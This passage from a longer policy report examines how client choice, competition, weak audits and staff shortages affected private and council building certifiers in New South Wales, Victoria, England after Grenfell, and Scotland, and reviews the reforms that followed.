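Reputation had a strong effect in Hubbard's study. Drivers could not check a mechanic's diagnosis, but they remembered how their last test had gone and seemed to learn something about other drivers' tests. Reputation protected them from garages that invented faults to sell repairs. It also rewarded garages for passing dirty cars, because drivers wanted a pass and the people who breathed the exhaust did not choose the garage.

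In Chile, existing stations became more lenient about six months before a new competitor opened. Barahona and colleagues think the stations were building a reputation for easy passes while they were still the only ones in town. A reputation for missing defects can raise L, and a reputation for strictness can raise q, so reputation belongs on both sides of the honest-reporting condition.

The effect of competition depends on who chooses the inspector. Reputation encourages careful work when the people choosing can learn how good the inspections are, want defects found and can easily switch inspectors. A person who hires a surveyor before buying a house wants to know about any damp. Large clothing brands also want to know about defects in their suppliers' factories, because a deadly fire can damage the brand. This is consistent with the finding that auditors reported more violations when the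 company buying the goods paid for the audit. Even these clients may not discover a poor inspection until something goes wrong.

A client's mild interest in an honest inspection may not be enough to keep it strict. Chilean drivers had some reason to want an honest check of their own brakes, yet pass rates for safety checks rose by about as much as those for emissions. Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents and suggest that drivers may have learned about faults despite passing, then repaired them later or driven more cautiously. The resident of a new flat is less likely to notice a missing fire seal.

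A developer who sells flats and moves on usually doesn't want defects found. That could change if buyers paid more for flats approved by a strict certifier, or if lenders or insurers refused certificates from a lax one. Either would give developers a commercial reason to choose a strict certifier, but buyers, lenders and insurers would need to know which certifiers were strict. Pass rates alone might not show this, because they could also reflect how careful the builders were.

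Publishing certifiers' pass rates could even make matters worse, because it would help developers find the lenient ones. California's regulators kept individual garages' failure rates private, and drivers still tended to find the lenient garages. Lenders and buyers would learn more from a list of the defects that each certifier missed and back-checks later found, although developers could use that list too.

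## What went wrong with private certifiers in Australia?

Australian states gave private certifiers broad responsibilities, let builders influence who was appointed and, for about two decades, seldom checked the certifiers' work. Over the same period, developers turned to tall blocks of flats, whose buyers depend heavily on the certifier. The number of flats built each year in blocks of four or more storeys rose from 30,000 in 2007 to almost 90,000 in 2015, according to *Building Confidence* (Shergold and Weir, 2018), a review commissioned by the country's building ministers.

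### From appointment to occupation

In New South Wales, a developer who wants to build a block of flats needs planning consent, usually from the council. A council or private certifier then checks the detailed design and issues a construction certificate. Before work starts, the developer must also appoint a principal certifier, who ensures that inspections happen at set "critical stages" and decides whether to issue the occupation certificate. The NSW Government's submission to a parliamentary inquiry, *Inquiry into the regulation of building standards, building quality and building disputes* (2019), describes this process and a shorter one for routine projects, in which a certifier can grant planning and construction approval for an ordinary one- or two-storey house in a single certificate. A private certifier can therefore approve such a house at every stage, from design to occupation,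 without any approval from the council.

In 2019 Lambert pointed out that to pass the final test, a building had to be suitable for occupation and not inconsistent with the approved plans, but the law did not explicitly require it to conform to the National Construction Code, which contains Australia's technical building rules. He also found the law vague about what the critical-stage inspections were meant to establish.

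Victoria calls the same professional a building surveyor. The owner appoints a private or municipal surveyor, who checks the plans and issues a building permit. The surveyor or an inspector then visits at set points, such as before workers pour the footings and when the frame is complete, and the surveyor finally issues an occupancy permit. A surveyor who finds faulty work must direct the builder to fix it, and the builder cannot charge for the repair. The Australian Building Codes Board, which writes the national code, recommends that other states give surveyors the same power to direct repairs in *Integrity of private building surveyors and their role in enforcement* (2021).

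Both states gave owners the right to appoint the certifier, but builders could easily choose one themselves. According to Lambert's draft report to the state government, *Independent Review of the Building Professionals Act 2005* (2015), builders in New South Wales normally picked the certifier for a new house and often did not tell the owners that they had options. From 2013 the state required a written contract between the certifier and the owner, but they rarely signed one for houses. A family might build one house in a lifetime, while a builder could send the certifier work every month, so the certifier had far more to lose by upsetting the builder.

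In September 2016, Victoria banned builders from appointing a private surveyor on a home owner's behalf, though builders could still recommend one. Shergold and Weir doubted that such formal rules would remove the problem, because even owners who make the appointment themselves will be influenced by the builder or designer. Such a ban does very little for a block of flats, because the developer is the owner.

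### What the two reviews found

Lambert saw an inherent conflict between the certifier's public duty and the need to win work from builders and developers. Council certifiers also competed for jobs, but they answered to the council, so their conflict was milder. The state had done little to offset these conflicts. When it set up the Building Professionals Board to regulate certifiers, the plan was to audit one in every 66 developments each year. By 2015 the board was doing no audits because its small staff was busy with complaints. Complaints took six months on average to resolve, and often a year or more, so some councils had stopped making them.

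A certifier's chance of being caught, p in the honest-reporting condition, was tiny. A certifier who approved a defective wall was at risk only if somebody noticed, complained and persisted. Lambert put the state's spending on building regulation at 24.2 million Australian dollars a year, compared with 46.5 million in Victoria, and thought even the lower figure was an overstatement because it included some planning and consumer protection work.

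Money alone does not explain the failures. In 2011, Victoria's Auditor-General found that 96% of the building permits examined did not meet minimum building and safety standards, according to Government Career's *Victorian Auditor-General releases permit report*. The state's regulator could not show that surveyors, municipal or private, were doing their job. The 96% figure covers permits and does not measure how many finished buildings were dangerous.

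Shergold, a former head of the prime minister's department, and Weir, a building regulation lawyer, looked at the whole country. Most regulators told them that they had never proactively audited private surveyors or had started only in the previous three or four years. The audits mostly checked paperwork. Only two of the eight states and territories had suspended or cancelled a private surveyor's registration.

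Shergold and Weir also described how the inspection system had failed to keep up with design-and-construct contracts, which make the builder responsible for finishing the design. A surveyor approves an early set of drawings. The builder then changes products and details to save money, and sometimes produces the new drawings only just before the work, if at all. Some surveyors insisted on amended plans, but many approved the changes, let them pass or never learned of them. The finished building could differ substantially from the original drawings, so a certifier who relied on those drawings would be checking it against an outdated design.

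Shergold and Weir tended to agree with some of the people they consulted that private certification had made many of these problems worse, but they put more weight on weak supervision and on poor cooperation between governments and surveyors. Their evidence came from 55 meetings, written submissions and earlier reports. They did not inspect a sample of buildings, so their review is much better evidence of how defects got through than of how many did.

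Neither review recommended abolishing private certification. Lambert thought most councils in New South Wales could no longer take back the work, and he remembered the delays when they had done all of it. Shergold and Weir left each state to decide how to divide the work and made 24 recommendations that would apply whoever did the inspecting. These included a code of conduct for surveyors, a duty to report suspected fraud and significant departures from the approved plans, and a published government strategy for auditing large buildings.

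### Opal Tower and Mascot Towers

On Christmas Eve 2018, residents had to leave Opal Tower, a newly opened block of 392 flats at Sydney Olympic Park, after structural faults appeared. In response, the state government announced a major audit of certifiers, according to Smart Property Investment's *'Safety blitz' set for NSW new-builds in 2019*. It also asked three engineering professors to find the cause.

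The professors concluded that the tower was sound overall but that some concrete beams and the wall panels resting on them had failed locally. Faults in design and construction both contributed. Some beams were designed too weak to meet the national code and Australian standards. During construction, workers only partly filled joints between beams and panels with grout, which concentrated the load on a smaller area, and one damaged panel contained reinforcing bars of the wrong size.

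The investigators of the damage at Opal did not trace it to a certifier's decision, but they recommended that independent registered engineers check the structural design of such buildings and inspect critical work on site. A tower's certifier is usually a generalist who relies on the engineers' own certificates rather than recalculating the strength of each beam, so a more scrupulous certifier might still have missed the design error at Opal.

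Mascot Towers, a block of 132 flats near Sydney airport, was about ten years old when its residents had to leave in June 2019. Engineers had found cracks in the main supporting structure. The suspected causes were defects in the tower and excavation for a new building next door, and the owners and the neighbouring developer disputed who was responsible. If the tower had been badly designed or built, its certifier had failed to prevent it from opening, but an inspection ten years earlier could not have found cracks caused by the later digging.

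Both towers became symbols of failed certification, although there is little evidence against their certifiers. They are better examples of how little a generalist can learn by inspecting a complex structure. Leaks and missing fire seals are stronger evidence of weak inspection, because a careful inspector can often see the bad work before someone covers it.

### How common were the defects?

The University of New South Wales sent a survey to 10,000 randomly selected flat owners across the state and published the results in 2012. Lambert reports that 72% of respondents had identified two or more defects in their building. The share was 85% in buildings completed since 2000. Three-quarters of the owners who had found defects in these newer buildings said that some remained unrepaired. Leaks and cracks were the most common complaints.

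These rates probably overstate the problem. Only 1,020 owners took part, and those with defects had more reason to respond. Several replies could also describe the same block, and the survey was not limited to serious defects. A 2011 national consumer survey of randomly chosen participants found a lower rate among a broader group. In New South Wales, 30% of people who had recently bought building or renovation work reported a problem, compared with 28% nationally.

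The state later surveyed recently completed blocks of four or more storeys, asking only about serious defects, and reported them in 39% of blocks in 2021 and 53% in 2023. The people who run the buildings answered the survey, so blocks with known faults may again have been more likely to be included. The rise also doesn't prove that builders were getting worse, because the survey counts only defects that somebody has found, and owners had more reason to hire an engineer to look for them after Opal and Mascot.

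None of these surveys measures how often certifiers failed, because a defect might be somewhere that no required inspection covers. But the surveyed buildings were occupied, and a new building needs a certificate to be legally occupied. If even a quarter of new blocks had serious defects, buyers could rely on a certificate much less than they thought.

### The Codes Board's principles

In March 2021 the Codes Board published ten proposed principles for private surveyors, based on Shergold and Weir's advice, and asked for comments. States could adapt them. Only the owner would appoint the surveyor, and nobody could later transfer the contract to the builder. The owner could use an agent, but the surveyor would have to send inspection results and orders directly to the owner, so that a builder acting as agent could not withhold them.

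Appointing a surveyor would require a written agreement, and the surveyor would have to notify the council within a set time, such as five business days. The agreement could not require anything contrary to the surveyor's legal duties. The agreement and notice would make clear who was responsible for a project, which matters when a builder and two certifiers each think someone else checked the fire doors.

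Once appointed, a surveyor could not be replaced without the government's consent. The Australian Building Codes Board also proposed making it an offence for another surveyor to take over a project improperly. This would help a surveyor who rejects a wall halfway through construction to stay on the project, but the developer could still hire someone else for its next building.

To stop surveyors from checking their own work, the conflict rules would let them explain the standard requirements to a designer, but not say how to amend a plan and then certify the result. A surveyor who had recently (perhaps in the past 12 months) given the same owner, builder or designer separate advice would have to decline the appointment. A financial interest in the land, the work or the contractors would also disqualify a surveyor, and the bans would extend to the surveyor's relatives, employers and business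 partners. These rules lower V, the value of a client's future business, but V still includes the fee for certifying the client's next project.

Every decision by a private surveyor would be open to review, so a family could challenge the approval of a badly built house. But in a block of flats, the developer is the only owner during construction and is much more likely to appeal against a refusal than an approval. The board's proposed reporting duty would help future residents more, because a surveyor would have to tell the regulator about suspected fraud or seriously unsafe work within about 48 hours.

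### Why New South Wales kept client choice

The state government came close to changing who selects the certifier. In its reply to Lambert, the NSW Government (2016) supported 72 of his 150 recommendations in full or in part. It also promised, though he had not asked for this, to let the regulator help choose the certifier for projects with a high risk of non-compliance or doubts about independence.

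In October 2018 the responsible minister published three options, which EAC's *Conflicts of interest between building certifiers and developers will be stamped out* (2018) summarises. Under rotation, the developer would choose from three certifiers drawn at random. Under a "cab rank", the next certifier on a list would get the job. The mildest option would let the developer choose but require certifiers to take a three-year break from a client after a certain period. MBC Group's *Regulating the independence of building certifiers* notes that the scheme was meant for buildings of more than three storeys, with over 2,000 square metres of floor space and a value above 5 million Australian dollars.

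The opposition went further, and NSW Labor's *Election Costing Request Form* (2018) describes a policy of randomly assigning a certifier to every applicant who chose a private one. Labor lost the election in March 2019, and neither rotation nor the cab rank became the general rule.

In 2015, Lambert had already rejected assigning certifiers from a list. He argued that certifiers would wait their turn for work instead of competing for it, and that capable, motivated ones would have no way to build a business. That drawback matters less if developers reward speed and leniency instead of good inspection.

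The Property Council (2022), which represents developers, raised the more practical objection that the regulator might assign a certifier who lacked the skills for a particular kind of building. Separate lists for houses, tall blocks and hospitals could largely solve this, and Lambert had assumed that any scheme would need them. The council also reported that officials said they were highly unlikely ever to use the power to appoint certifiers. Governments elsewhere have had more experience with independent assignment.

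The Building and Development Certifiers Act 2018 instead tightened the rules around client choice. It passed on 31 October 2018, weeks after the minister announced the options. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the Act brought certifiers under a new registration system, with terms of up to five years rather than one. It also strengthened the conflict-of-interest offence and banned the use of building contracts to influence which certifier the owner appoints. Alex Greenwich, an independent member of parliament, welcomed these changes but warned in *Building and Development Certifiers Bill 2018* that certifiers would always feel pressure to sign off work while builders and developers hired and paid them.

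The Act did not take effect until July 2020. In the meantime, Lambert complained that it was "a case of form over substance". He counted eighteen reports, including his own, that had urged the state to reform its building industry over about twenty years.

### A regulator that can stop the certificate

The more important change came after Opal and Mascot. The state appointed a Building Commissioner in 2019, and the Residential Apartment Buildings Act 2020 let the government block the occupation certificate, which a developer needs before residents can move in. Developers must notify the regulator months before applying for the certificate. Inspectors can then enter the site, order repairs or stop the work. If they find a serious defect, the regulator can prohibit the certifier from issuing the certificate.

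A delay at that point is expensive because developers in New South Wales sell many flats before building them, and buyers normally pay most of the price only when the building is ready to occupy. An order that holds up the certificate delays those payments while the project loan accrues interest. The developer still chooses the certifier but cannot choose the government inspector, so finding a lenient certifier is worth less than before.

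The Owners Corporation Network (2020), which represents flat owners, said the commissioner's audits of buildings nearing completion were due to start on 1 September 2020, using experienced designers, contractors and certifiers. *The NSW Construction Reform Strategy* (de Valence) describes how the state also required designers and builders of flats, from July 2021, to declare that their work complied with the code. This meant the certifier was no longer the only person vouching for the building in writing. A separate regulator, Building Commission NSW, took over in December 2023.

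Inspectors now visit houses too. They choose sites partly by risk and partly at random, and can issue stop-work orders, rectification orders and on-the-spot fines, according to Building Commission NSW. The random visits are especially useful because, unlike complaints and risk-based visits, they could show how common defects are in ordinary houses.

On 1 July 2025, Victoria replaced the Victorian Building Authority with the Building and Plumbing Commission, which handles builder regulation, dispute resolution and home-building insurance together. Previously, an owner with a leaking roof might have had to deal with several bodies, each of which could treat the leak as another body's responsibility. The Victorian parliament also gave the commission power to order builders to fix defects after people have moved in.

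### What the audits found

In May 2025 the New South Wales Building Commissioner, James Sherrard, presented the first audit of every certifier in the state whose registration was limited to houses and other small structures. The audit covered 427 certifiers, 235 private and 192 employed by councils. Auditors examined the records of 728 house projects, 423 certified privately and 305 by councils.

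Sherrard (2025) reported that some certifiers had relied on photographs for critical-stage inspections and that some reports lacked key information, but did not say how many. A photograph shows only what the photographer chose to include, so steel bars could be missing just outside the frame. It may even show the wrong site. One inspection report marked the work satisfactory while listing parts of it as incomplete. In another case, a certifier issued the occupation certificate without establishing whether a missed inspection had been unavoidable.

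Many certifiers also knew little about the official practice standard, although following it is a condition of their registration. Auditors were concerned about foundations too, because some certifiers had accepted an assumed soil type without evidence. If the soil is more reactive than assumed, it can swell and shrink enough to crack the house.

The published results do not separate private certifiers from council ones, so they cannot show whether letting clients choose their certifier made inspection worse. They also describe records, which may not reflect how well a house was built. Of the certifiers, 38% had not issued an occupation certificate since July 2023, so fewer people are available to do the work than the register suggests.

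In November 2024, a smaller audit of 38 blocks of flats found non-compliant work by both council and private certifiers, including missed requirements for critical-stage inspections, fire safety deficiencies and approvals based on the wrong edition of the building code. By May 2023, earlier state audits had recorded 85 breaches in 21 developments certified by councils and 140 in 49 developments certified by 11 private certifiers. The council-certified developments had more breaches on average, but the regulator tends to audit where it expects problems, so the figures can't be used to rank the two groups.

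The best-documented improvement by 2026 is in supervision. In 2015 the regulator carried out no proactive audits of certifiers, but by 2025 it had examined the records of everyone registered to certify only houses. Its staff visited more than 850 regional building sites in 2025, the most in any year, according to Building Commission NSW. These checks raise p, the chance that a bad certificate will have consequences.

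Showing that buildings have improved is harder. A count of visits measures effort, and a better regulator will find more defects even if builders are making fewer. In the same 2025 presentation, Sherrard estimated that one fault in the damp-proofing of brick walls would be evident in 90% of new houses. The state's Auditor-General plans to audit in 2026–27 whether agencies are carrying out the 2020 reforms effectively, according to the Audit Office of NSW's *Building regulation*.

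### Do certifiers take the blame for builders?

Certifiers reply that they did not do the defective work. Complaints to the state about home building partly support this defence. In 2014–15, about 65% concerned workmanship and 6% concerned faulty design. The NSW Government accepted in 2016 that quality control was the builder's job. A certifier who visits a site a few times cannot supervise every tradesperson on it, and some of the most important work is covered over between visits.

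Lambert thought most certifiers were conscientious but had been given a job that nobody could do properly on a complex building. One person was responsible for checking structure, waterproofing, electrical systems and fire protection, often with incomplete drawings. Lambert wanted each specialist to certify their own part and be responsible for it. The declarations required since 2021 partly do this. After a fire at Melbourne's Lacrosse tower, a tribunal also divided most of the blame among the surveyor, the fire engineer and the architect.

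Surveyors also told Shergold and Weir that when they reported a builder who refused to fix a problem, the authorities sometimes ignored them or began investigating the surveyor. A surveyor who expects that response has little reason to risk losing a client by reporting, even if they have no wish to be lenient. Insurers put more pressure on certifiers by making their cover scarce and expensive.

This defence is more convincing when a beam was miscalculated than when the certifier inspected the work by photograph. A certifier's job is to look for builders' faults, so those faults cannot excuse a failure to look. Council certifiers also had poor results, which suggests that training, workload and supervision matter as well as client choice. But New South Wales councils compete with private firms for the same applicants, so their results cannot show how inspectors would behave if applicants could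 not go elsewhere.

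## Did private inspectors fail in England, or did the whole system?

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread to the outside walls and killed 72 people. Builders had covered the tower in new cladding during a refurbishment that ended the year before. The local council, the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, was the building control body for that work, so a ban on private inspectors would not have changed who checked the cladding. But the public inquiry concluded that competition for clients had weakened building control in councils as well as in private firms.

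### What the council's inspectors missed

*Phase 2 Report* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024) traces the council's work from the architects' first enquiry in June 2012 to the completion certificate in July 2016. The architects did not apply for approval until August 2014, after some demolition had begun. Their drawings arrived nearly two months later and were incomplete. They did not identify the type of panel or the insulation behind it, and some still showed zinc panels, although the design team had been considering aluminium panels with a plastic core for many months. The inquiry found that the council should have rejected the application. John Hoban, the senior surveyor in charge, explained he had been trying to "work with" the applicant.

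On 10 November the council's fire engineer advised that building control could not approve the plans, because they lacked information about the system for clearing smoke. Eight days later Hoban told the architects that a formal decision would follow shortly. He recalled approving the plans on condition that the outside wall met the official fire guidance, but the inquiry found no record of any conditions and no evidence that the council ever sent the decision. The council also could not find its paper file on the project.

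Hoban's manager saw little point in rejecting an incomplete application, because the builders could carry on regardless. The manager also thought the legal time limits did not suit projects in which the contractor finishes the design during construction. The inquiry found this evidence "rather disturbing", because it meant the law had to give way to industry habits.

Hoban tried to visit the site once a month, but went much less often while workers were installing the cladding, and not at all between mid-May and mid-August 2015. He said he was busier by then and trusted the professionals on the project. He knew the builders were using the aluminium panels, but didn't know how their plastic core would behave in a fire. He accepted a published statement that the insulation suited tall buildings, without checking whether the wall in the manufacturer's fire test matched the one at Grenfell. He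 also missed badly fitted cavity barriers, which are meant to stop fire spreading through the gap behind the panels.

Hoban had worked at the council for more than 25 years, but Grenfell was his first project to add cladding to a residential tower, and his manager did not know that. Since a reorganisation in 2013, each surveyor had taken whatever work came from one part of the borough, however complex. Hoban told the inquiry that he had been "swamped", according to Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell 'reviewing 130 projects at once'*. His manager disagreed and said he had 30 live projects, the trade magazine Building reported. The figures of 130 and 30 may not count the same things.

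The honest-reporting condition explains little of this, because Moore-Bick and colleagues accepted that Hoban believed the work complied when the council issued the certificate. Heavier penalties for false passes might have made him more careful, but they would not have given him knowledge of how the panels burned. The council later admitted that it should not have issued the certificate.

Inspectors were also only one of several protections that failed. Moore-Bick and colleagues declined to name a single cause of the fire and described decades of failure by central government and the construction industry. In a large government test in 2001, aluminium panels with the same kind of plastic core burned violently. The government did not publish the result or warn builders. The inquiry attributed most of the errors in the refurbishment to incompetence and carelessness, and found dishonesty in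 a few cases, mainly among manufacturers of building products.

### How competition affected both sides

The inquiry based its case against competition on how the industry had come to see building control. Clients, contractors and even architects often treated inspectors as a source of advice and help, and inspectors encouraged this by cooperating with applicants instead of enforcing the rules rigorously. In its opening statement of the problem, the Building Control Independent Panel (2025) quotes the inquiry's explanation that private firms had a commercial interest in winning and keeping customers, and that competing with them gave councils a similar interest.

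Hoban's wish to "work with" the architects fits this account, but it is weak evidence that competition was the cause, because an official with a monopoly may also want to be helpful or to avoid an argument. The architects asked the council in 2012 what its fee was likely to be, but the inquiry's account of the council's checks does not show Hoban passing anything for fear of losing business. The inquiry called commercial interests only one of the causes of the relationship.

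The evidence is stronger for the National House Building Council (NHBC), England's first approved inspector. It provides warranties for 70 to 80% of new homes and is the country's largest building control inspector, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 60*. A housebuilder that fell out with the NHBC over an inspection might therefore move its warranty business as well as its inspections. The inquiry concluded that the NHBC had failed to keep its inspections free of commercial pressure, and had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely they used combustible insulation on tall buildings. Inside Housing's *NHBC fire engineer accepts 'corrupting' influence of desire to collaborate with industry* reported that a former NHBC surveyor accepted in evidence that the wish to collaborate with the industry over this insulation had been "corrupting".

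The NHBC replied that it had no part in the Grenfell refurbishment. *Written Closing Submissions on behalf of the National House Building Council* added that neither the local council nor the architects and contractors had used NHBC guidance when considering the cladding. That is a good answer to the charge that the NHBC caused the fire, but it does not explain why the NHBC accepted combustible insulation on other tall buildings.

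Selling warranties and inspections together could also make an inspector stricter, because a warranty provider may have to pay for the defects it misses. The Building Control Independent Panel heard this argument, but also heard that some providers used warranty income to subsidise cheap inspections and combined the two sets of visits to save money. It saw no reason in principle to ban selling the two together, as long as providers charge transparently and someone independent oversees them.

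### No choice of inspector for tall buildings

The Building Safety Act 2022 ended clients' choice of building inspector for "higher-risk buildings", mainly blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, along with hospitals and care homes of that height. A new national body, the Building Safety Regulator, is the building control authority for all of them. Work on a new tower cannot start until the regulator has approved the design, and residents cannot move in until it has approved the finished building. An incomplete application like the one for Grenfell should now hold up the project, so the regulator has a good reason to reject it.

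For everything else, which is most building work, Parliament still let clients choose between the council and a private firm. But the Act made every individual inspector, public or private, register, and had the new regulator oversee them all.

The regulator was soon causing long delays, which had once made municipal inspection unpopular. By 2025 it often took more than six months to decide on designs for new towers, although the legal limit was twelve weeks. Developers blamed staff shortages and unclear guidance, while the regulator blamed poor applications. An inspector whose clients cannot switch to a competitor has less reason to be lenient, but it also loses no business by being slow.

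The panel heard that handling the queue for towers was also putting pressure on the regulator's ability to oversee ordinary building control. It was uneasy that the regulator both made decisions on towers and supervised the system, and it suggested that a separate national body could take over the decisions. The government had already begun to move the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency where it started, and to make it more directly accountable to ministers.

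### Fees, visits and the missing stages

The inquiry had asked whether people with a commercial interest should carry out building control at all, and whether a national authority should do it instead. In 2025, the UK government gave the question to an independent advisory panel chaired by Judith Hackitt, who had led the government's review of building regulations after the fire. The government hoped for a report that autumn, but the panel submitted it in March 2026. The government published it on 20 May.

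The panel found that competition could push fees below the cost of a proper inspection. Private firms can set their own fees, but regulations from 2010 limit what councils can recover through theirs, and councils cannot charge for some duties, such as enforcement. Councils also often spend the money their inspectors bring in on other services. A private firm can therefore undercut the council by planning fewer visits, while the council struggles to pay for the inspectors who are supposed to step in when a private firm fails.

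In its 2025 statement, the panel said that, at least until the 2022 Act, developers often chose the lowest quote that promised the quickest sign-off so that they could sell their buildings. It promised to check whether they still did. In its final report, the panel expressed concern that pressure from clients, rather than risk or complexity, was determining how often inspectors visited common types of building. Price competition can reduce inspections in this way even when no inspector lies.

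In 2012 and 2013 the government removed several of the points at which builders had to notify the council during construction. The panel thinks this arguably made inspection more discretionary, allowing clients to buy fewer or less intrusive visits than the work needed. It heard of small commercial refits that had no meaningful oversight, and of housing developments that were built without anyone noticing that the accessibility rules had changed. Some inspectors also check only a sample of the work, which led to concerns about workmanship and the reliability of their findings.

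The panel asked the government to consider a minimum set of inspections for standard types of building, with fees high enough to pay for them. Careful firms would then no longer lose work to rivals that skipped visits. However, New South Wales already required inspections at critical stages, and some certifiers there relied on photographs, so required visits are useful only if somebody checks that inspectors go and look properly.

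Some building work gets no outside inspection because registered tradespeople may certify their own work. This began with gas and electrical work and later spread to other trades, including some kinds of insulation. The panel thinks self-certification works well for gas and electrics, where regulators license installers and reassess them. It is much more critical of schemes with weaker oversight, and links failures in self-certified work, such as insulation, to serious illness and deaths. It thinks self-certification should continue only where building control or another third party provides robust oversight.

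The panel's evidence is broad but mostly qualitative. It consulted industry bodies and a group representing Grenfell's survivors and bereaved families, visited inspectors around the country and invited written evidence for four weeks. It did not inspect a sample of buildings, and it could not rely on official figures because the existing data do not reliably record inspections, results or enforcement. The report is therefore good evidence of the pressures that inspectors describe, but not of how many unsafe buildings those pressures produced.

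### When a private firm hands back a project

A private firm in England takes on a project by submitting an "initial notice" to the council. The firm can check the plans, visit the site and tell the builder what is wrong, but only the council can issue a formal compliance notice or stop notice. If the builder refuses to fix a serious fault, the firm has to return the project to the council, which is called a reversion. Projects also revert when a firm closes or can no longer act for another reason.

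A firm that wants formal action must therefore give up the job, so q, the chance of losing the client after a true fail, is 1 for the current project. The panel heard that some firms delay escalating problems to protect their relationship with the client. By the time the council takes over, the builder may have covered the foundations and drains, and the council's inspectors have to work out what is underneath.

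Councils also complain that some firms hand back work they should have kept. The panel had heard of such "unreasonable" reversions by July 2025. Both complaints can be true, since a firm can profit by keeping a valuable client too long and by quickly dropping a small job that has become troublesome. Queensland's certifiers used their exit clauses in a similar way.

Reversions can also encourage firms to underprice their work. The panel reports "some evidence" that private firms charge too little for projects and inspect them too little, sometimes under pressure from clients. It argues that this weakened the firms' finances over time and led some to close, including the Assent Group, a private building control business. When such a firm closes, councils inherit its projects and must find inspectors for them at short notice. The clients have already benefited from low fees, and the public now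 bears part of the cost.

The panel mentions Assent only briefly and doesn't present the company's accounts. Low fees are a plausible explanation for its closure, but firms were also adapting to the 2022 Act's new professional standards around the same time. The closures do show that councils need spare capacity to act as the backstop for a private market. The Dutch suspensions of 2026 raised a similar problem.

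Councils can prosecute but often lack the staff, legal support or willingness to do so, and the panel found that enforcement was rare. A builder who ignores a private inspector may therefore face little risk even after the project goes back to the council.

### Two thousand inspectors short

England has about 2,000 fewer building inspectors than it needs, according to regulator data that the panel cites, and another 1,500 are likely to retire by 2035. Nearly 250 council authorities and about 80 private firms compete for inspectors. Councils often lose newly trained inspectors after a few years, because local government pay scales prevent them from matching private salaries. The losses are worst among inspectors qualified to check more complex buildings.

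The panel supports the registration that the 2022 Act introduced, but heard that the process relies too heavily on exams and may drive experienced inspectors into early retirement. It recommends giving more weight to experience and continuing training. But Hoban had plenty of experience and still did not understand the cladding, a gap that an assessment based on years of service could easily miss.

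A shortage of inspectors does harm whether or not clients can choose between them. It can lead to fewer and shorter visits when firms compete for clients, and to delays in approval when one regulator must approve every building. Removing client choice would give inspectors one less reason to be lenient, but it would not end the shortage. The panel wants immediate public funding to help councils recruit and keep staff, followed by fees that cover the full cost of the service.

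### What the panel would build instead

The panel concluded that nobody designing a system from scratch would let builders choose their own regulator. Its long-term plan is to end that choice for all building work. New public organisations called Building Control Bodies would assign each project to an inspector based on risk, competence and capacity. They would be independent of councils and fewer in number than today's council departments, with each covering a larger area.

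Public projects would go through the same process. A council renovating its own tower block would no longer get approval from its own department, so this proposal addresses the conflict of interest at Grenfell more directly than a ban on private inspectors would.

Private firms would stay in business. In the panel's preferred version, the new bodies would make the statutory decisions and leave client services to private firms and council-owned companies. The new bodies would eventually issue the completion certificates too. In the alternative, they would also employ inspectors and serve clients directly. The panel likes this less because a body that both assigns work and competes for it may favour its own staff.

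Until the full system is ready, clients could state which provider they prefer, and the new bodies would make the final decision. The panel expects most of these decisions to be automated using existing data. This arrangement would help avoid a sudden collapse in the private firms' business, but it could also preserve much of their old incentive to please developers. If the new bodies nearly always granted the client's preference, a strict firm would still lose work. The effect of the transition therefore depends on how often, and on what grounds, the new bodies refuse a preference.

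Some of the panel's proposals could start sooner, including one that would let private firms issue compliance and stop notices while public bodies kept the power to prosecute. An inspector who found a dangerous fault could then act at once without handing back the project. That should reduce delay, but a stop notice may anger a developer more than a quiet warning would, and the developer could still choose another firm next time. The new power is therefore likely to work best alongside independent assignment.

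The panel also wants a national digital system that records applications, inspections and results in the same way everywhere. Planning Portal's *Building control at a turning point* (2026) argues that the other reforms depend on it. Planning Portal handles online planning applications, so it has an interest in digital reform, but the argument is sound, because a body cannot assign work by competence and capacity without knowing how well inspectors perform and how busy they are. Publishing the results would also be safer once clients could no longer use them to find a lenient inspector.

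### What the government has accepted

The government published its first response to the Building Control Independent Panel on the same day as the panel's report. Ministers accepted the panel's overall diagnosis. On the principles for reform, such as independence from commercial incentives and consistent treatment of similar work, the government describes its response only as an "initial position". It promised to analyze the recommendations further, with public consultation where needed. The central recommendation, to end client choice for ordinary buildings, is therefore still under consideration.

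The government also listed work under way that it considers consistent with the panel's principles, including measures on staffing, funding and data. Those measures could improve inspections without changing who selects the inspector. In August 2026, *Building Control Independent Panel* (2026), a notice from the private inspection firm SOCOTEC Building Control, still described the government's position as an initial response with more analysis to come.

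### What inspectors say in their defence

Council inspectors told the panel they spend their days "firefighting". Dangerous structures, reversions and complaints from the public interrupt planned inspections and leave little time for training. Council and private inspectors both object to the regulator's performance measures, which providers called costly and too complicated. The panel largely agreed and recommended cutting the measures to no more than 20, focused on matters such as whether inspections were sufficient and whether enforcement followed.

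Councils and private firms work together well in some areas, but in others the panel found distrust and heard of hostile attacks online. Each can point to a real failing in the other. Councils complain about private firms' cheap quotes and abandoned projects, while private firms expanded partly because councils lacked the capacity to do the work.

Public and private inspectors can also fairly object, as Australia's certifiers do, to being blamed for builders' faults. The panel praised the professionalism of both groups, but considered it unfair and unsustainable to rely on their integrity to make up for badly designed incentives.

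### Scotland, where only councils inspect

Scotland offers a rough test of how much of this is due to private inspectors, because it never opened the job to them. Scottish councils check plans and building work themselves, so a builder who dislikes the council's inspector cannot hire a private one. Registered engineers may, however, certify that a structural design complies with the rules.

Early one morning in January 2016, a storm brought down about nine tonnes of brickwork at Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh before the children had arrived. Engineers then found similar faults elsewhere, and the council closed 17 schools that spring. Metal ties hold the outer layer of a wall to the inner one, and the bricklayers had set too few of them deeply enough into the mortar. An inspector can see these ties only while the wall is going up.

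An independent inquiry led by the architect John Cole put most of the blame on poor building work and poor supervision by the contractors. A private consortium had financed and built the schools, and the council had relied heavily on the consortium to check its own work. The council's building control staff did not catch the faults either. Hackitt's *Building a Safer Future* noted that the Scottish Government had commissioned a further review of building regulation because of serious structural failures.

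Edinburgh's council inspectors had no private competitors, so fear of losing clients to them cannot explain what happened there. More likely, council staff visited too seldom to see many of the walls while they were still open, which can happen under any system that leaves daily supervision to the builder. But a handful of badly built schools cannot show whether Scottish inspectors miss more or fewer defects than English ones. That would require inspecting similar buildings in both countries with the same methods, including opening up some of the walls.

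## Can liability and insurance keep inspectors honest?

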